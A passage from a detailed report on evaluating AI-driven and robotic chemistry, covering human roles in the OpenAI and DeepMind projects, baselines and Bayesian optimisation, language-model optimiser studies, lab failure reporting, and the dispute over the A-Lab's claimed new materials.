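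| Planning experiments | Made small corrections, ruled out one solvent and gave the final approval | Adjusted the plan for 384 experiments |
| Laboratory work | Prepared reagents and consumables, and helped with basic operations | Ran several experiments of their own between automated rounds |
| Interpreting results | Unclear; GPT-5.4 and Maria did the main analysis | Tested the products and found the incompatible ingredients |
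| Next round | Approved and corrected the experiments, as before | Told the system which ingredient to replace |
| Confirming and reporting | Repeated 14 pairs by hand and wrote the manuscript | Unclear |

The OpenAI project is closest to L3 on Kumar and colleagues' autonomy scale, the level at which equipment runs machine-generated procedures and people authorise the key steps. The Google DeepMind project seems to be at about the same level, although people had to do more of the scientific reasoning after the first plate failed.

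It would be more useful to report labour and decisions separately than to count interventions. In a simple count, a hundred refills of a reagent bottle, which take labour but no chemical judgement, would outweigh finding the incompatible ingredients, a single intervention that probably decided the outcome. Choosing four proposals would also count for little, although it discarded almost everything the model had suggested. It would also help to record what the system had proposed before each decision, what the person changed and how long it took.

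We could not tell from even a complete log whether an intervention was necessary. In the OpenAI project, the largest correction was to avoid the solvent DMSO, which chemists feared would react with the stronger oxidants. The correction probably made the comparison between TEMPO and those oxidants fairer to the oxidants, but did little to improve TEMPO's results. Nobody ran the uncorrected plan, so we can't tell whether the problem was real. A laboratory that runs thousands of small reactions could set aside one plate to test the model's original plan, as long as it was safe.

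### Rejected proposals and failed wells

In the OpenAI project, experiments supported three of the four proposals tested, or 75%, with a Wilson interval of 30% to 95%. The model had ranked thousands of proposals, from which chemists selected these four. The 75% therefore describes the whole selection process and is weak evidence about a typical proposal by GPT-5.4. Testing a few randomly chosen proposals from further down the ranking would show whether higher-ranked proposals were more likely to succeed.

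In the press account of the Google DeepMind project, the three sets of experiments had 1 success in 384, 37 in 96 and 6 in 7, or 44 in 487 (9%) overall. The overall rate understates how well the final process works, because most of the failures came from an ingredient that the team later replaced. The 86% success rate for the seven one-pot runs leaves out the failures that led to them. A report should give the figures for each round and the total number of experiments needed to reach the final procedure.

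Some wells fail because a robot dispenses too little liquid or a measurement goes wrong, so their results are not evidence about the chemistry. Researchers need to set the rule for excluding such wells beforehand, or they may look for technical faults only where the result is disappointing. For example, if 10 of the 96 wells in the second automated round had failed for technical reasons, excluding them would have raised the success rate from 39% (37 of 96) to 43% (37 of 86). Agents such as the one Aspuru-Guzik describes can flag failed experiments automatically, but a report should still give the rate both with and without the flagged wells.

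### Whether other laboratories have repeated the results

No independent replication of either result seems to have been published as of early December 2026. OpenAI named replication as a next step in June. Four outside chemists had reviewed the preprint and supported its claim of novelty, but they did not repeat the experiments. The 14 bench reactions are a real check on the screen, although chemists on the same project ran them. On Kumar and colleagues' scale of evidence, the TEMPO result has therefore reached level 5 (prospective experimental success) but not level 6 (independent replication). The same seems to be true of the Google DeepMind result, which became public only a few days ago.

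The TEMPO result should be easy to check. The preprint's supporting information contains the procedures and full tables of conditions, and the starting materials came from commercial suppliers. Another laboratory could repeat the 14 bench pairs without a robot or a language model, and test more electron-rich boronic acids to see where TEMPO stops helping.

Giving GPT-5.4 and Maria the same prompts again might not lead to the same discovery, because the model might rank other proposals first and the chemists might choose differently. Both published successes also come from one company's laboratory and involve the same chemistry agent, which Molecule.one sells access to. A good test would be to start the system ten times with goals chosen by outsiders and report all ten outcomes.

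## Tests that isolate what the language model contributes

Both Molecule.one projects combined a language model, a chemistry agent, a robotic laboratory and chemists who steered the work. When such a system finds a better reaction, any of these parts could be mainly responsible, which Kumar and colleagues call an attribution problem. In one of their examples, a 2025 project on electrochemical oxidation, researchers found high-yield conditions for eight drug-like compounds. Language models searched the literature and wrote code, but a conventional machine-learning model predicted which molecules would react.

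### Ablations, baselines and equal budgets

An ablation removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged. AutoLabs, for example, replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini. A baseline is a different method that attempts the same task, for comparison.

Suppose a laboratory gives four systems 20 runs each to improve a reaction. Random choices reach a yield of 50%, a language model 60%, a statistical optimiser 70%, and the model and optimiser together 85%. Comparing only the combined system with random choices would show a gain of 35 points, but the optimiser alone accounts for 20 of them. The language model's contribution depends on the baseline. Used alone, it yields 10 points more than random choices, but a laboratory that already has an optimiser would gain 15 points by adding it.

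For this reason, Kumar and colleagues want researchers to compare language models with strong purpose-built methods, and to give both the same number of experiments. If 5% of the possible sets of conditions are good, 20 random picks will include at least one good set 64% of the time, and 50 picks will do so 92% of the time. A system that gets more experiments can therefore seem better at choosing conditions than it is. Any results a system is given at the start should also count toward its total, unless the systems it is compared with get the same results.

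### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next reaction

The usual baseline is Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for finding good conditions in few experiments. It fits a model to the results so far, predicts the yield of every untried set of conditions, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The most common model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar yields, so its predictions are less certain for conditions that differ more from those already tested. A formula called an acquisition function then combines the predictions and their uncertainties to pick the next experiment.

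Suppose the best yield of aspirin so far is 70%, and three sets of conditions remain to be tried. Set A is close to the current best, set B uses an untested type of catalyst, and set C resembles earlier failures.

| Conditions | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Chance of beating 70% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 2 points | 84% | 2.2 points |
| B | 65% | 15 points | 37% | 3.8 points |
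| C | 40% | 10 points | 0.1% | Almost none |

Expected improvement is the average gain over the current best, where any result below the best counts as zero:

EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ its standard deviation and b the best yield so far. Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. For B, z is −0.33 and the expected improvement (EI) is −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 = 3.8. An optimiser that maximises EI runs B, because the possible gain is large even though B will probably yield less than 70%. One that maximises the chance of any improvement runs A. If B then yields 50%, the model lowers its predictions for similar catalysts and becomes more certain about them.

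The method needs the conditions as numbers. The simplest way is to write 1 for each chemical present and 0 for each one absent, but this doesn't show when two solvents are nearly alike. Researchers can instead supply descriptors, such as a molecule's size and charge, though choosing good ones takes skill. A language model might help here, since its training text includes a great deal about which chemicals resemble each other.

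### Fifty players against an optimiser

The best-known comparison with people predates chatbots. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) turned a palladium-catalysed reaction into an online game. They first ran all 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands, 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations. Fifty chemists and engineers from Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities then searched for the best yield, choosing five reactions at a time, up to 100 in total. The website showed them the measured yield of each reaction they chose. Players could not consult books or websites.

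The optimiser started from five random reactions and reached the best yield in all 50 simulated searches, usually within 50 experiments. Only three of the 1,728 combinations gave that yield, so 50 random picks would include one about 8% of the time. Of the 50 players, 28 got within 1% of the best yield. The players' first batches were better on average than the optimiser's random ones, but the optimiser was ahead after the fifth batch.

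Part of the gap arose because most players stopped before using all their experiments. If we assume that every player who stopped early would have found the perfect conditions in the next batch, the difference between people and the optimiser is no longer statistically significant. That assumption is very generous to the players, so the optimiser probably was better on this reaction. But the comparison covered only one reaction, and all three of the best combinations used an unconventional ligand that experienced chemists might be slow to try.

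Shields and colleagues also started the optimiser from the players' first choices. This gave it an early advantage that had mostly disappeared by the later batches. Prior knowledge, whether from a chemist or a language model, may therefore matter most when only a few experiments can be run.

### Closed-loop chemistry without a language model

RoboChem-Flex is a self-driving laboratory that doesn't use a language model. It pushes small slugs of liquid through a reactor and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the next reaction conditions (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026, *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*). The cheapest version costs about $5,000, but a person has to take the samples to a shared instrument.

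The team tested the system on six live case studies. In the first, which attached a fluorine-containing group to a small ring molecule, the system ran 15 initial experiments and reached a 71% yield after 13 more. It then explored other conditions for 21 runs and found nothing better. A larger batch gave an isolated yield of 70%. In another case study, the drop was larger, from 58% in the small-scale runs to 42% in the larger batch.

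The fifth case study is the most relevant to language models, because the optimiser used prior knowledge from another source. The team first searched extensively for the best conditions for one Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, then passed the results to a model that also covered a second, related reaction. The search for the second reaction needed only eight experiments, and the isolated yield was 90%.

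We can't conclude from this that RoboChem-Flex is better than Chemma, which reached 67% within 15 runs, because the reactions and the available choices were different. People also did much of the thinking for RoboChem-Flex by picking the reactions, the candidate catalysts and the range of each setting. It would be a useful baseline for testing an agent on the same reaction. Other laboratories could build it, since the code and hardware designs are openly available, according to the University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026).

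### Language models inside the optimiser

Chemma's search combined a language model, Bayesian optimisation and human judgement, and the 67% yield measured in the laboratory is the result of all three. To isolate Chemma's contribution, researchers would need to repeat the search using the optimiser alone, with the same list of ligands and solvents and the same number of runs (15).

In BO-ICL, the language model has a narrower role. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, use it in place of the Gaussian process, without changing its weights. The prompt describes earlier experiments and their results, and the model predicts the result of a new one, with an uncertainty. An ordinary acquisition function can then use these predictions.

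Kumar and colleagues report that BO-ICL matched or beat Gaussian processes on several benchmarks. They also used it to choose catalysts in live experiments on a reaction that turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide and water. Chemical equilibrium limits how much carbon monoxide any catalyst can produce at a given temperature, and the search came close to that limit within 6 iterations from a pool of 3,700 candidates and within 10 from a pool of 360,000.

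The chance of success by random picking depends more on the share of candidates near the limit than on the size of the pool. If that share were 10%, ten random picks would find at least one such candidate 65% of the time. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 1%. The live result is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of that share or a parallel search by another method. Live tests can also give poor results. In the preprint *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis With In-Context Learning* (2023), a proposed nickel catalyst gave a carbon monoxide yield of 3.2%, which was lower than expected. Nickel also promotes a side reaction that makes methane.

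*GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) keeps the Gaussian process and uses a language model only to represent the experiments. It writes each set of conditions as a sentence, which the language model converts into a long list of numbers called an embedding. It trains both models together as results arrive, so that conditions with similar yields end up with similar embeddings.

The GOLLuM preprint includes an ablation on stored results for 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions that make five products. In 50 iterations, the optimiser found 24% of the top 5% of reactions with fixed embeddings and 43% with trained embeddings, or roughly 10 and 17 of the 40 best reactions for each product. Fifty random picks would find about 6%. Chemistry-specific descriptions also did better than the fixed embeddings of general language models. Much of GOLLuM's advantage on this task therefore came from training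 on the reaction results, and less from the language model's pretraining.

The final version of the study, published on 28 August 2026, covers 23 tasks. Kumar and colleagues report that GOLLuM had the best average rank and matched traditional Bayesian optimisation with over 40% fewer experiments. GOLLuM also shortens preparation. In EPFL's *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery*, Schwaller says that researchers can start "from day one" instead of spending six months on descriptors.

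A language model can also turn an expert's hunch into starting assumptions for the optimiser, as in a method by Mottafegh and Ahn that Kumar and colleagues describe. If the results contradict the hunch, the software gives the hunch less weight. This design seems sensible because it limits the damage from confident but wrong advice.

### Language models in place of the optimiser

The most direct comparison is *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025), from Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon. It tested 18 language models against six versions of Bayesian optimisation and random choice. At each step, the language model received the list of possible reactions and all the results so far, explained its reasoning and chose the next reaction. Each method ran 20 searches of 20 experiments on each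 of six stored datasets.

The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal. Their lead was clearest on Buchwald–Hartwig reactions and on a reductive amination. On one of the two Suzuki datasets, random choice typically came close to 100%, so that dataset could not separate good methods from bad. Some models wasted experiments by suggesting reactions they had already suggested, which an ordinary optimiser never does.

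Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth dataset, which covers Chan–Lam couplings of primary sulfonamides, the reaction type GPT-5.4 later worked on. The goal was to raise the yield of one product while keeping a by-product low. Most conditions had about three measurements. Bayesian optimisation led when the researchers used the lowest value for each condition, but some language models led when the researchers used the highest. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to single good results. *Large Language Models as Generative Bayesian Policies* also treats poorly calibrated uncertainty as a weakness of language models, and adds a Gaussian process to correct for it.

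The limit of 20 experiments probably favoured the language models, because so small a budget may reward prior knowledge over learning from results. In the game by Shields and colleagues, the optimiser took 25 experiments to outperform people, so a longer contest could end differently.

The other is that the methods could choose the starting materials as well as the conditions. The Buchwald–Hartwig dataset, for example, has 16 options for one reactant, and a language model can get a high yield by picking one that reacts easily. Doing so takes real chemical knowledge, but a chemist who needs a particular product has no such choice. Shields and colleagues kept the product fixed, and Ranković and Schwaller searched for each product separately, which is closer to ordinary laboratory work.

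### Replayed data and live experiments

In a replayed test, the software looks up the result of each chosen reaction in a table of past experiments, whereas in a live test a person or machine has to run the reaction.

| Test | What chose the experiments | Live or replayed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields and colleagues | People, or Bayesian optimisation | Replayed for the game | Optimiser always found the best yield; 28 of 50 players came within 1% |
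| RoboChem-Flex | Bayesian optimisation | Live | Good conditions in six case studies |
| Chemma | Language model, optimiser and people | Live | 67% isolated yield within 15 runs |
| BO-ICL | Bayesian optimisation with a language model as predictor | Both | Near-equilibrium yield in 6 and 10 iterations |
| GOLLuM | Bayesian optimisation with trained embeddings | Replayed | Over 40% fewer experiments |
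| MacKnight and colleagues | Language models, Bayesian optimisation or random choice | Replayed | Leading models matched or beat the optimiser on five of six datasets |

Replay needs no new lab work, so researchers can repeat each search many times and allow every method the same number of reactions. But it leaves out blocked tubes, spoiled reagents and any reactions missing from the table. Language models pose a further problem because the table may have been in their training data.

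### Prior knowledge or memorised results?

MacKnight and colleagues argue that the models drew on general chemical knowledge. Their main evidence is that the models did well on a dataset of amide couplings that they considered unlikely to be in the training data because it was so recent. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the preprint they cite for the dataset seems to date from 2024 and some of the tested models came out in 2025. The Buchwald–Hartwig results, where the language models had one of their clearest leads, had been public since 2018.

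On the Chan–Lam dataset, several models improved substantially when the researchers put the complete paper behind the data into the prompt. The researchers took this as a sign that background reading can help with unfamiliar chemistry. But a paper on the best conditions for a reaction also contains part of the answer, so the improvement is equally good evidence that leaked answers could raise a score.

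Language models probably contribute some real chemical knowledge, because their training data includes textbooks as well as tables of yields. A model can predict that a strong base might destroy a delicate molecule without having memorized a specific dataset. But a formula fitted to laboratory results usually beat the models on *onepot-Bench 0*, which is a reason to doubt that such knowledge is enough to replace measured data.

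The live results from Chemma and BO-ICL are harder to explain by memorization, at least where the reactions were new. But they come from combined systems, so they are weaker evidence of what the language model contributes. The replayed tests have better controls but a greater risk that the model had already seen the answers. MacKnight and colleagues themselves call for live tests on reactions whose best conditions are not yet known.

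Such a test could have four groups: an optimiser alone, a language model alone, the two together, and a language model given code names instead of chemical names. If the model did much worse with code names, its knowledge of chemistry must have been helping, since it could not have memorised results for an unpublished reaction. With five searches per group and 20 experiments per search, the trial would take 400 reactions. That is well within the capacity of a laboratory like Molecule.one's, although the 20 experiments in each search would have to be run one after another.

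## Failure reports and disputed products

When a reaction gives no product, the fault may lie in the written procedure, the robot that ran it, or the software that interpreted the result. Each fault needs a different remedy. A better language model would not fix a jammed rack of tubes, for example. The table sorts failures by where they arise, using a robot that makes aspirin as the example. The last column shows whether a benchmark that compares the written procedure with a known one could have caught the mistake.

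| Where the failure arises | Aspirin example | Could a text benchmark have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | 0.5 mL of anhydride instead of 5 mL | Yes, although the error might barely lower the score |
| Missing tacit step | No instruction to dry the flask | Only if the known procedure mentions drying |
| Ambiguous option | "Heat for 5 to 60 minutes" | Yes, if it penalises open choices |
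| Physical fault | The pipette draws up air instead of anhydride | No |
| Misread measurement | Software records leftover salicylic acid as aspirin | No |

Many of the best-documented cases come from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It mixes powders, heats them in furnaces and identifies the products by PXRD. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a 17-day campaign that tested 353 recipes for 57 target materials. (These are the corrected figures. The original ones led to a dispute, described below.)

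To produce the A-Lab's recipes, one program looked for materials similar to the target among 33,343 procedures that software had extracted from the literature, and reused their ingredients. Another program predicted the heating temperature. Neither was a present-day chat model, so the A-Lab's failures are direct evidence about recipes learned from the literature but only indirect evidence about recipes from a model like ChatGPT.

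### Mistakes and gaps in the recipe

In AutoLabs, GPT-4o treated a 1% stock solution as the pure additive. The Johns Hopkins model's recipe for LaNiO₃ called for conditions that were not oxidising enough. Both are clearly errors in the content of the procedure, and a text benchmark with a good reference recipe could have caught them.

A procedure can also specify the right amounts but lose part of an ingredient during heating. For one target, CaCr₂P₂O₉, the A-Lab used ammonium phosphates as the source of phosphorus. The formula has two phosphorus atoms for every three metal atoms, a ratio of 0.67. In the supplement to their paper, Szymanski and colleagues report a ratio of 0.37 after heating, so more than 40% of the phosphorus had probably evaporated. A benchmark that checked the amounts against the formula would have passed this recipe. Ammonium phosphates did not cause this problem in targets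 containing manganese, because manganese oxides react with the phosphate before it can evaporate.

The first four recipes for another phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, specified heating to 1100 °C and gave glassy samples containing little of the target compound, probably because the powders melted. At 800 °C, the same mixtures formed two simpler phosphates that had little tendency to react further. The A-Lab's search program then tried other combinations of ingredients, one of which formed a different intermediate and reached a yield of 75% at 1000 °C. A competent chemist might well have written any of the first four recipes, and the builders of a benchmark could have marked them wrong only if they already had a recipe that worked.

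Invented reagents should be easier to catch, because no supplier sells them. People also list compounds that don't exist, usually by accident. The A-Lab supplement twice lists an ingredient as NH₄H₄PO₄, almost certainly a misprint for NH₄H₂PO₄, since the charges in the printed formula don't balance. Software can detect this kind of imbalance without a reference recipe.

Missing steps are harder to detect. Solids react only where their grains touch, so ceramic chemists often regrind the powder and heat it again. The A-Lab's software could not add this step. Szymanski and colleagues blame slow reactions for 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. They retried six of the 11 at higher temperatures, and reground and reheated the other five by hand. Each method produced one more target. For the remaining nine, slow reaction is a reasonable guess based on calculated energies, but the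 usual remedies did not work.

Ambiguous recipes leave the operator to choose a method, and two trials of one Johns Hopkins recipe followed different ones. The A-Lab avoided one such choice by averaging temperatures. Its model proposed a temperature for each of up to five combinations of ingredients, and the laboratory heated them all to the average so that they could share a furnace. The average may suit none of them. If three combinations work best at 700 °C and two at 1200 °C, all five are heated to 900 °C.

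### Jams, spills and broken crucibles

Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (*Scientific American*, June) that the A-Lab's robots can't always recover by themselves when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out overnight. When they can't, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Equipment built for people also causes difficulties. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

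The A-Lab also produced one of the few published fault rates. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average exception rate of about 3.9%. An exception is a fault that pauses a task until somebody intervenes. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick up an object, caused 89% of exceptions, and communication problems between devices caused the rest. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples, or roughly 12.

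The 3.9% could be a share of samples or of tasks. If it is a share of samples, there would be about 14 exceptions among 353 recipes, or slightly less than one a day over 17 days. If it is a share of tasks, and each sample goes through the five tasks that the supplement names, there would be about 69 exceptions, or four a day, and about 18% of samples would need help at least once (1 − 0.961⁵). The supplement plots the rate separately for each task, so the higher number seems more likely.

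Neither number measures downtime. A jam that a student clears in five minutes counts the same as one that lasts until morning. The A-Lab's modular design limits downtime because a fault at one station does not stop the others. The exception rate generally fell over time as the team learned which faults to expect.

Equipment faults can go unnoticed if they don't stop the robot. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that make real biology experiments differ from planned ones. A partly clogged needle might dispense half the intended volume, or a temperature sensor might drift by several degrees, without setting off an alarm. The run then looks like a chemical failure, and an agent may abandon a good procedure. According to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning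 (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), robots in most self-driving laboratories handle objects without real-time error detection.

Cameras can help detect some of these faults. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) tested whether models that interpret images could judge the state of a laboratory bench. In 39 cases the model had to decide whether everything was ready for a step, and in 36 whether the step had been completed properly. Most models were worse at judging readiness, which matters because spotting a misplaced tube before the step can save the sample. A camera image also can't show whether a clear liquid is the right one.

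Google has tried a different way to give its agents information about the lab bench. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, describes agents that design molecules and test them with laboratory robots. The agents work through VERID, software that tracks every item on the robot's deck. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) explains that VERID records the reagent, volume and liquid height in each well, along with facts such as whether a lid is blocking access.

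VERID checks for collisions, mismatched containers and pipettes that would draw up air before it sends commands to the robot, as Zhang Mengran reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* ("AI agents complete closed-loop wet-lab tests on their own", 2026). It also keeps video and a log of every action, but the log can miss errors. If a pipette tip leaks, for example, the recorded volume will be wrong unless a sensor or a person notices. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still check the protocols and supervise the robot.

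### Misread measurements

An experiment can run correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion. In one of Google's tests, an agent screening molecules against myoglobin, a muscle protein, seemed to have found a better one, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise the protein. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A text benchmark might have flagged a missing control but could not have detected the false signal.

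OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark designed to test for this kind of mistake. It gives agents raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. This is plausible, since authors tend to publish their clearest images.

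Teams with expert chemists misidentify products too. Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) issued an *Author Correction* to their *Nature* paper on an organic synthesis robot because they had misidentified one compound. The A-Lab dispute, by contrast, concerned nearly every product.

### The claim that the A-Lab made 41 new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* on 29 November 2023, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Two more targets formed after people intervened, for a total of 43.

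Less than six weeks later, chemists at Princeton University and University College London posted the first version of a critique. In the published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the 43 materials was new and argued that the A-Lab had not made most of the targets.

The original paper had classed 36 of the 43 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

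- In 24 cases, the target was an orderly version of a known, disordered compound, and there was no evidence of the order.
- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- In 8 cases, the structure used for the fit was not the one originally predicted.
- In 3 cases, other chemists had already reported the compound.

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" accepts that the A-Lab made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, though the evidence for two was weak. All three were already known.

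### How a good fit can be wrong

X-rays reflected from parallel layers of atoms reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Chemists plot the measured intensity against 2θ. With the copper X-rays that most laboratories use (λ = 1.54 Å, where 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), layers 4.20 Å apart can give a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacings in the crystal, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are.

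In Rietveld refinement, software starts with an assumed structure or mixture and calculates its pattern. It then adjusts the spacings, amounts and peak shapes until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

R_wp = √(Σw(y_obs − y_calc)² / Σw·y_obs²)

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w is a weight. Suppose a pattern has only three points, with heights of 100, 60 and 5, and equal weights. A model that leaves out the smallest has an R_wp of 4.3%. A model that includes all three but makes the tallest 10% too high has an R_wp of 8.6%, so it looks worse. Yet the small peak may be the only difference between a new compound and a known one.

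At the A-Lab, a neural network proposed which compounds were present, and a second program carried out the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the second program to reduce R_wp in as few steps as possible, using patterns from eight samples of one compound. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, which was a narrow basis for analysing targets that contained 33 different elements. The program's reward did not depend on whether known compounds could explain the pattern equally well.

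Ba₂ZrSnO₆ shows how a mixture can be mistaken for a single new compound. Related crystals often have similar spacings, so their main peaks nearly coincide, and a model of one compound can account for most of the pattern. The A-Lab's fit left several smaller peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances: BaSnO₃ (44% by weight), BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ (21%), and two leftover starting materials, tin oxide and zirconium oxide.

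Mg₃NiO₄ shows how a disordered known compound can be mistaken for a new one. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and can mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. In the predicted Mg₃NiO₄, the metals alternate in a regular pattern, so neighbouring layers contain different atoms and should produce a small diffraction peak at 21.1°. The measured pattern lacked this peak, as expected for a random mixture, where neighbouring layers are the same on average and their reflections cancel at that angle.

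The width of the repeating unit also matched a random mixture. It was 4.203 Å, compared with 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å for nickel oxide. If the width changes in proportion to the composition, nickel made up (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) = 26% of the metal atoms, close to the 25% in Mg₃NiO₄. The ingredients had therefore combined in the right proportions, but into a type of material that chemists had studied for decades. Mg₃NiO₄ was also the target that Szymanski and colleagues had obtained by regrinding.

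The X-ray pattern can't always show whether a product's atoms are ordered. Tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordering them barely changes the pattern. The ordered version of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should have an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### The reply and the correction

Leeman and colleagues describe an early response in which the Berkeley group conceded that the A-Lab did not match human standards. The group maintained that the A-Lab was a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, after which chemists could improve the synthesis. It also said that the materials were new to the A-Lab.

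Szymanski and colleagues had formally responded by January 2026 with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty. They had meant only that the materials were new to the platform, and other chemists might already have made them. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed one target that they had mistakenly included in the training data and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

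| Count | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Software finds any amount of the target | 41 of 58 (71%) |
| Original paper, main product only | Target is most of the product, without human help | 34 of 58 (59%) |
| Leeman and colleagues | Target has the predicted structure, even if already known | 3 of 58 (5%) |
| Leeman and colleagues, new materials only | Nobody has reported the material before | 0 of 58 |
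| Corrected paper | Manual analysis finds any amount of the target, ordered or disordered | 36 of 57 (63%) |

Much of the gap between 5% and 63% comes from whether a disordered version of the target material counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues say it should not, because order can change a material's magnetism, conductivity and catalytic behaviour. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs magnesium, nickel and oxygen in a certain ratio. But a claim to have discovered a new material needs the stricter criterion, a point largely conceded in the correction.

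The disagreement about poor fits is harder to resolve. Leeman and colleagues worked from published graphs and say their own fits are not definitive. Szymanski and colleagues had the original data and report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. Identifying the elements in individual grains would probably settle more of these cases than another round of fitting.

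The corrected 63% is the best available estimate of how often the A-Lab made its target in some form, but a poor estimate of how often a recipe works. Szymanski and colleagues note that many samples contain prominent by-products, and only 30% of the 353 recipes produced any of their target. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still gives the old figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

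Newer prediction tools have the same difficulty with disorder. Researchers used MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials, to predict a supposedly novel compound, TaCr₂O₆, but the material they made was disordered (Juelsholt, 2025, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*). Juelsholt warns that such tools often lead people to classify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

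### What a failure report should contain

Leeman and colleagues had to trace the A-Lab's diffraction patterns from graphs. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measured values by adding the traced fit to the traced error curve. A file of the original measurements would have saved this work and made their conclusions easier to check.

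At a minimum, a useful failure report covers every attempt, includes the raw data, and records each repair and who made it. The table gives an invented example for the aspirin robot.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Run 7 of 12, with the exact commands sent and the version of the model that wrote them |
| Fault | The filter clogged, and the robot stopped at 02:10 |
| Repair | New filter fitted at 02:45; the crystals sat in the liquid for an extra 35 minutes |
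| Who made it | A technician on site, following written recovery steps |
| Raw data | Weights, infrared spectrum and melting-point readings, as saved by the instruments |
| Interpretation | Aspirin with some salicylic acid, according to the software; a chemist agreed |
| Likely cause | Physical fault, because the same procedure ran normally in run 8 |

Both the list of attempts and the raw data have to include the failures. Software that can mistake a known compound for the target can also miss a target that is present. The A-Lab recorded about 250 recipes as producing no target, and outsiders would need the X-ray diffraction patterns from those attempts to look for missed successes. The data file published with the paper contains the patterns from successful syntheses.

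A description of the repair lets readers judge whether the result can still be credited to the original procedure. Freeing a jammed rack usually leaves the chemistry unchanged, unless the delay affects the reaction, but regrinding a powder and heating it again amounts to a new recipe. Szymanski and colleagues handled this well by separately reporting the two targets they obtained after repairs, which raised the success rate from 63% to 67%.

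It matters who made the repair because another laboratory may not have anyone who can do the same. At the A-Lab, most exceptions have a prepared recovery program with step-by-step instructions, so a new student could probably handle them. If only the engineer who built the robot can fix a fault, the same system will be much less reliable in another laboratory. Recording how long each repair took would also measure downtime, which the A-Lab's exception rate does not include.

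The likely cause given in a failure report is an interpretation, so the report should include the evidence for it. Repeating the run with the same procedure is often the simplest test. If the aspirin robot fails at the same step three times, each time with a new filter, the crystals may be too fine, and the recipe's cooling instructions may be at fault.

For disputed products, Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring composition as well as structure, and never relying on a fit statistic alone. They also want researchers to state in what sense a material is new and to test whether known materials could explain the data. For the aspirin robot, that means comparing the product's spectrum with those of both aspirin and salicylic acid, and recording both comparisons.

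## Tests of hazard awareness and trials with inexperienced users

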